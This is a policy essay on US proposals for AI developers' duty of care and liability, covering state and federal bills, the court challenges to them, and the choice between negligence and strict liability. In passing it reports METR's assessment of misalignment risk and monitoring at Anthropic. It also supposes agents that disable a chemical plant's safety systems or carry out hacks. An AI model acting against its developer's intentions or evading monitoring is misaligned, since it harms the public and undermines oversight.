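Proposals to protect children cover a different kind of harm. California's AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of listed harms, such as encouraging self-harm or disordered eating. Its supporters, including the advocacy group Common Sense Media, argued that companies were testing emotionally persuasive products on children, who are especially likely to trust and depend on them. Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 because he feared it would amount to a ban on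 chatbots for minors.

He had a point about the wording. Under a reasonable care standard, a company could offer a chatbot that had good safeguards but still carried some risk. AB 1064's test was whether the chatbot could foreseeably do harm at all, and few general-purpose chatbots could pass it. The Kids Online Safety Act, which the Senate passed in 2024 but the House did not, would have applied the milder standard, requiring online platforms to take reasonable care in designing features that affect minors. Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of its two lead sponsors, later wrote a duty of care towards users of every age into the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act.

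### The Senate talks of September 2026

The idea of a duty to prevent catastrophic harm resurfaced in the US Senate in 2026, when Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating an AI safety bill. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist, reported that senators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The talks also covered government testing of models, a role for the courts in blocking releases, and preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

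The Senate idea would let the secretary require a developer to show that it had taken reasonable care, possibly before anything had gone wrong. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to gather the evidence and convince a court that the developer had been careless. The Senate idea would keep the reasonable care standard but bring back part of what "reasonable assurance" had required. Its strength would depend on what the secretary could do if the developer's proof was inadequate.

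In early September, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the senators disagreed over how far the bill should go, though it was still the most likely route to a law that year. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) noted that President Trump's opposition to regulation made agreement harder. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not Cruz's partner in the talks, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes her separate framework for catastrophic risks.

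Time was also short. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that by the middle of the month there was almost no chance of a law before the November elections. On 29 September they reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz, who said he was frustrated, told them that without a bipartisan agreement the committee could not take up the bill until the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress.

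### The FRONTIER Act

The House has a more developed bill, which takes a different approach. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a broad draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's main provisions on frontier models as transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent verification, with a three-year limit on state laws. The two introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and a revised version followed in November. Obernolte's office presented the July bill as protecting the public from catastrophic risk while giving developers one national standard instead of a patchwork of state rules.

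The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, mentions no duty of reasonable care. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and comply with it, as in California, and an independent auditor would check every year that they did. A new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to write rules setting minimum requirements for the frameworks. These requirements would fix the main weakness of SB 53, which lets developers choose how little to promise. The bill resembles Wheeler's plan without the general duty, so the under secretary could not penalise a company for neglecting an obvious danger that neither the rules nor its own framework covered.

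The largest developers, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development, would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safeguards. The benchmark in the summary is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which can be a looser test than reasonable care. Suppose a model has anticipated benefits of $50 billion and an expected catastrophic loss of $10 billion. It would pass even if the developer left out a further safeguard that costs $1 billion and halves the expected loss. The Hand formula would require that safeguard, because it would prevent $5 billion of expected loss.

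The July bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Violating an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The secretary would have more power than SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general, who would have needed a judge's permission first. But SB 1047 would have made the developer responsible for holding back a dangerous model, while the July bill would let the developer release it unless the secretary noticed the danger and acted.

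The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the kind of statute it means. Laws of general application, which should include negligence law, would survive. The bill does not list a state duty to take reasonable care over safeguards among either the obligations it would bar or the laws it would preserve. California could argue that it remained free to pass the central duty of SB 1047 again, without the audits, and a court would probably have to decide.

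LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to committee on 23 July. By early December Congress had enacted neither the FRONTIER Act nor a Senate bill with a duty of care. Any bill the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

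## Objections that the duty is too vague, unnecessary or too weak

### Too vague

A judge can compare the conduct of a surgeon or a lorry driver with decades of settled practice, but AI developers have very little settled practice, and their methods change with each generation of models. A company therefore has to guess before a release how much testing a jury will later consider enough. Unsettled safety norms also make it harder for injured people to prove that a developer was careless, as Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out.

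Companies can also turn this complaint into a constitutional argument. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, a US court may strike down a law if ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits, or if it lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. Courts apply the doctrine most strictly to laws that affect speech. Companies can make a separate argument under the First Amendment. If a law regulates speech because of its content, the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually fails. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), most major challenges to state laws on child-friendly design of websites and apps rely on these two arguments. Those cases are the best guide to how a duty of care for AI would fare in court.

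The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* in March 2026. NetChoice is a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. The act prohibited online businesses from using a child's data in ways they had reason to know were "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. California gave the example of using the data to connect a child with an abuser. The judges considered this an easy case and found no guidance in the act on harder ones, such as lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings.

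Other provisions made exceptions for practices in "the best interests of children". Family courts often use a similar phrase, but a family judge has the facts about one child, while a company would have to decide in advance for every child who might use its service. The court held that both phrases were probably too vague, and it kept the provisions containing them on hold while the case continues.

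The problem was the act's description of the harm. California argued that the words "reason to know" made the law clear enough, but the judges answered that a knowledge requirement doesn't help when nobody can say what the company is supposed to know. On that reasoning, a duty to take reasonable care against death or physical injury should be fairly safe from a vagueness challenge, but a duty to protect users' "well-being" would not be.

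Clear drafting does not solve the speech problem, however. Virginia set a precise daily limit on minors' social media use, but a federal court blocked the law on First Amendment grounds in February 2026, as DLA Piper's *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked* (2026) reports. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit also blocked California's requirement that businesses assess and mitigate the risk of exposing children to harmful material. A duty of care for chatbots could face the same objection because it would closely resemble that requirement.

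However, in 2026 the Ninth Circuit refused to block the California act as a whole. NetChoice had challenged every application of the act without showing which businesses and activities it covered, so the judges could not weigh the unconstitutional applications against the legitimate ones. A general duty of care for AI might benefit from this rule, because such a duty would apply to industrial agents as well as chatbots. Ariel Fox Johnson, an adviser to Common Sense Media who filed a brief supporting California, is more optimistic. In *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (2026), she notes that the same court largely upheld another California law, on addictive social media, in September 2025.

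A lawsuit in South Carolina will provide a more direct test. The state's design code took effect on 5 February 2026, the day the governor signed it, and requires online services to take reasonable care to prevent harms that include "compulsive usage" and "severe emotional distress". NetChoice sued four days later (Morrison Foerster, *The Youth Panic Playbook*, 2026). Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the duty as both vague and a form of censorship. NetChoice also asked for a preliminary injunction and filed its reply to the state's defence on 20 April (NetChoice, 2026).

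Supporters of such laws answer that California's mistake is easy to avoid. *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity*, by EPIC, a privacy group that supported California in the case, notes that the newer codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina leave out the phrases the court rejected. This answers the ruling well but its reasoning only in part, since a judge could ask where "compulsive usage" begins just as easily as what counts as detriment.

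The more general reply is that negligence law already applies reasonable care to nearly every trade, including new ones, and a legislature can make the standard more specific, as Ofcom's codes do in Britain. Some American state bills would offer a safe harbour to companies that follow the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm*. But the framework mostly describes how to organise risk management and sets no level of danger at which a developer must withhold a model.

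Outside experts can already judge a developer's safety work without an official standard. In October 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

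A court's view of these findings would depend on which duty the statute imposed. Negligence law requires fewer precautions when the risk is low, so Anthropic may well have taken reasonable care. Under a duty to provide reasonable assurance, which an early version of SB 1047 contained, the report would probably have failed. It is therefore fair to call a statute vague if it leaves unclear whether a developer must only keep the risk low or must also produce good evidence that it is low. A court or regulator would also need to see the material METR saw, including examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report. Those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

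The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September, may produce more concrete standards. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The auditors are supposed to check the companies' internal controls against minimum standards, but those standards are not due until 31 January 2027.

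If those standards are specific, a court could weigh them like any other industry practice, even though the accord is not binding. But they concern internal controls, and a company with an excellent procedure for approving releases could still approve a dangerous model.

### Unnecessary

Another objection is that developers already owe a common-law duty of care and that other existing laws cover much of the rest. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has brought several suits against AI companies, told Axios that consumer-protection and product liability law can meet much of the need while governments debate new rules. According to The Fulcrum's summary, the White House's policy framework of March 2026 recommends that Congress leave oversight to existing agencies and avoid open-ended liability rules that could generate excessive lawsuits.

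Suits against chatbot makers give this objection some support. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that stage that the output was speech, and let most of the case proceed, including the negligence and product liability claims. The judge allowed the product claims to the extent that they concerned defects in the app's design, but not the ideas its chatbots expressed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* presents the ruling as part of a trend towards treating AI systems as products.

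But that was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, in which a judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and asks only whether the law would give her a remedy. The decision does not bind other courts. Garcia and several other families settled with Character.AI and Google in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective, what a careful developer would have done, or whether the chatbot caused the boy's death. Axios reported that by August 2026 OpenAI faced a dozen suits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. Those suits could produce firmer answers if the parties do not settle.

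Settlements compensate families, which is a large part of tort law's purpose, but they give the next developer little guidance on what reasonable care requires. The common law develops through judgments, and companies have good reason to settle before a damaging one. A statute could answer some open legal questions in advance, for example by stating that an AI system is a product or that a developer owes a duty to people who never used it.

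It could also create specific duties that apply before anyone is hurt. In a statement to the US Senate, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, recommended duties to secure model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), to test for unexpected capabilities, and to monitor and report harm after release.

A statute could remove more legal protection than it added, because developers might use compliance to avoid liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), for example, would protect a developer from liability for critical harm if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. The bill defines critical harm to include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for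 catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported the bill.

Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is much worse than carelessness. Suppose a developer publishes its reports but negligently misses a flaw that lets its agent shut down the safety systems of a chemical complex, and 200 people die. The families could recover under ordinary negligence law, but under SB 3444 they could recover only if they proved recklessness. Victims of a smaller accident could still recover for negligence, so the bill would protect developers most in the worst disasters.

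There is a serious argument for this kind of trade. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes immunity as a "carrot" that a government can offer in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. In principle, the offer encourages companies to be open about their practices, but it makes sense only if the audit is demanding. SB 3444's main condition was that companies publish reports, which is little to give in return for immunity from negligence claims.

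A legislature can avoid the problem with a sentence or two in the statute. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would let a court consider a developer's compliance with safety rules without making it a complete defence.

### Too weak

Other critics think that a duty of reasonable care is too weak. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that victims of a catastrophe could rarely prove negligence because the evidence is inside the developer's laboratories. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, also find that secrecy about testing and safeguards makes liability hard to establish, but they propose better safety documentation, modelled on practice in industries such as nuclear energy and aviation software.

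This objection is sound but a little overstated. A claimant can obtain internal documents through the courts once her suit is under way, and in some cases she may not need them. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gave Axios the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault from the event itself. But a court cannot tell from a cyberattack or an engineered disease alone whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable.

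In July 2026 the institute published a model bill for state legislatures, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). It would make developers of frontier models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which means any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- more than $1 billion of property damage;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

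Deaths, injuries and damage over 12 months can be counted together, so a hundred separate deaths linked to one company's chatbots could qualify. Victims could sue without proving negligence or a defect, and a developer could not defend itself by showing that the model had acted unexpectedly. If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them, and the one that paid could seek a share from the others. Businesses that only use a frontier model would be exempt from this liability, and a developer could not use a contract to pass the cost on to them.

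The thresholds produce some odd results. If an accident killed 99 people and did $900 million of damage, the victims would normally have to prove negligence or a defect. If one more person died, none of them would have to. The neighbour injured by the burst tank would almost certainly gain nothing from the bill, though she would keep her common-law claim.

Victims would also still have to prove causation. If a terrorist had used a model and several textbooks and had help from a trained chemist, they would need to show that the model made the difference, and the developer might hold the only record of what the model told him. The institute's complaint about hidden evidence therefore applies to part of its own solution.

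Product liability is a compromise between negligence and full strict liability. Senators Durbin and Hawley's *AI LEAD Act* would create a federal right to sue AI developers for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties, or a defective condition that makes a system unreasonably dangerous. On the last ground, the developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care". The bill would count financial loss and some kinds of emotional distress as harm, so it could help the victims whom Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law would turn away. Individuals, state attorneys general and the federal attorney general could all sue.

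However, a claimant who alleges a defective design would generally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. This is much the same as proving in negligence that the developer could sensibly have done better. Under the bill's two exceptions, she need not identify an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", and a court may infer a defect from an accident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. The alternative-design rule also needs redrafting. It refers to the bill's provision on careless design but uses the words "unreasonably dangerous", which belong to the provision on strict liability, so a court would have to decide which claims the rule covers.

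Durbin and Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The Future of Life Institute has a state-level counterpart that would classify frontier models as products. The institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) explains that courts would judge whether a model was defective partly by its testing, security and means of human control.

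The most recent proposals concern AI agents. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley called for technology companies to be liable for attacks by their agents, which put him at odds with much of his party, as Roll Call reported in *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He and Senator Chris Murphy then introduced a bill to make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

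On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. The neighbour is one such third party, but she can already sue in negligence, so the act would help her only as far as it reduced what she had to prove.

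The three kinds of liability compare as follows:

| | What the victim must prove | Who bears the loss that reasonable precautions do not prevent | What the developer has a reason to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Harm, causation and a failure to take reasonable care | The victim | Take the precautions that a court would require |
| Product liability for design | Harm, causation and a defect, usually by identifying a safer design | Usually the victim | Adopt safer designs that are practical |
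| Strict liability | Harm and causation | The developer, as far as it can pay | Take every precaution that saves more than it costs, and withhold models whose expected harm exceeds their profit |

Strict liability does not necessarily make a developer more careful than negligence does. A strictly liable developer would install the $4 million safeguard for the plant agent because it prevents $5 million of expected loss, and the Hand formula requires it for the same reason. The remaining $5 million of expected loss falls on the neighbours under negligence but on the developer under strict liability. Strict liability therefore also gives the developer a reason to sell fewer agents, keep them away from dangerous plants, or look for safeguards that no court would have thought of.

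Commentary from the Institute for Law & AI supports strict liability on the ground that companies will do too much of a risky activity if other people bear part of the cost. It argues that SB 1047's rules were reasonable but would not have been enough.

### The case against strict liability

Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Judges have traditionally reserved strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which stay dangerous even when everyone is careful. The institute's bill declares that frontier AI belongs in this category. That is open to dispute because explosives usually do their damage directly, while many of the feared AI disasters require a criminal to misuse the model, and a developer cannot control every criminal.

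Usefulness also matters because a developer that pays for all the harm a model causes but collects only part of the benefit may withhold a model that would do more good than harm. This problem is worst for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Under the institute's bill, the developer would be liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe within five years of release, including one caused by a modified copy that it could not recall. Few companies would publish a frontier model on those terms. People who think open frontier models are too dangerous will see that as an advantage, but it would be a major restriction to impose indirectly through a liability rule.

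Strict liability also works badly when a developer cannot pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose a developer with $20 billion of assets could cause a $200 billion disaster, and a $15 million safeguard would cut the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The safeguard would prevent $100 million of expected loss, far more than it costs. But the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so under strict liability the safeguard reduces its expected payout by only $10 million, from $20 million to $10 million. Because that saving is less than the safeguard costs, the developer leaves it out.

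In negligence, the same developer might install the safeguard, because a careful developer owes nothing and its expected payout would fall from $20 million to zero. This is an advantage of the supposedly weaker rule, but it depends on victims being able to prove that the safeguard was left out. If they could prove it less than three-quarters of the time, the developer would again save money by leaving it out. The Future of Life Institute's point about hidden evidence is therefore crucial to the choice between the two rules.

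Neither rule would persuade this developer to spend $50 million on the safeguard, even though the benefit to everyone else would exceed that cost. Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer with enough capital would charge more for a riskier model. For decades, American nuclear operators have had to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund. The institute's strict-liability bill doesn't require insurance, so the victims of a $200 billion disaster could win every case and still recover only a tenth of their losses.
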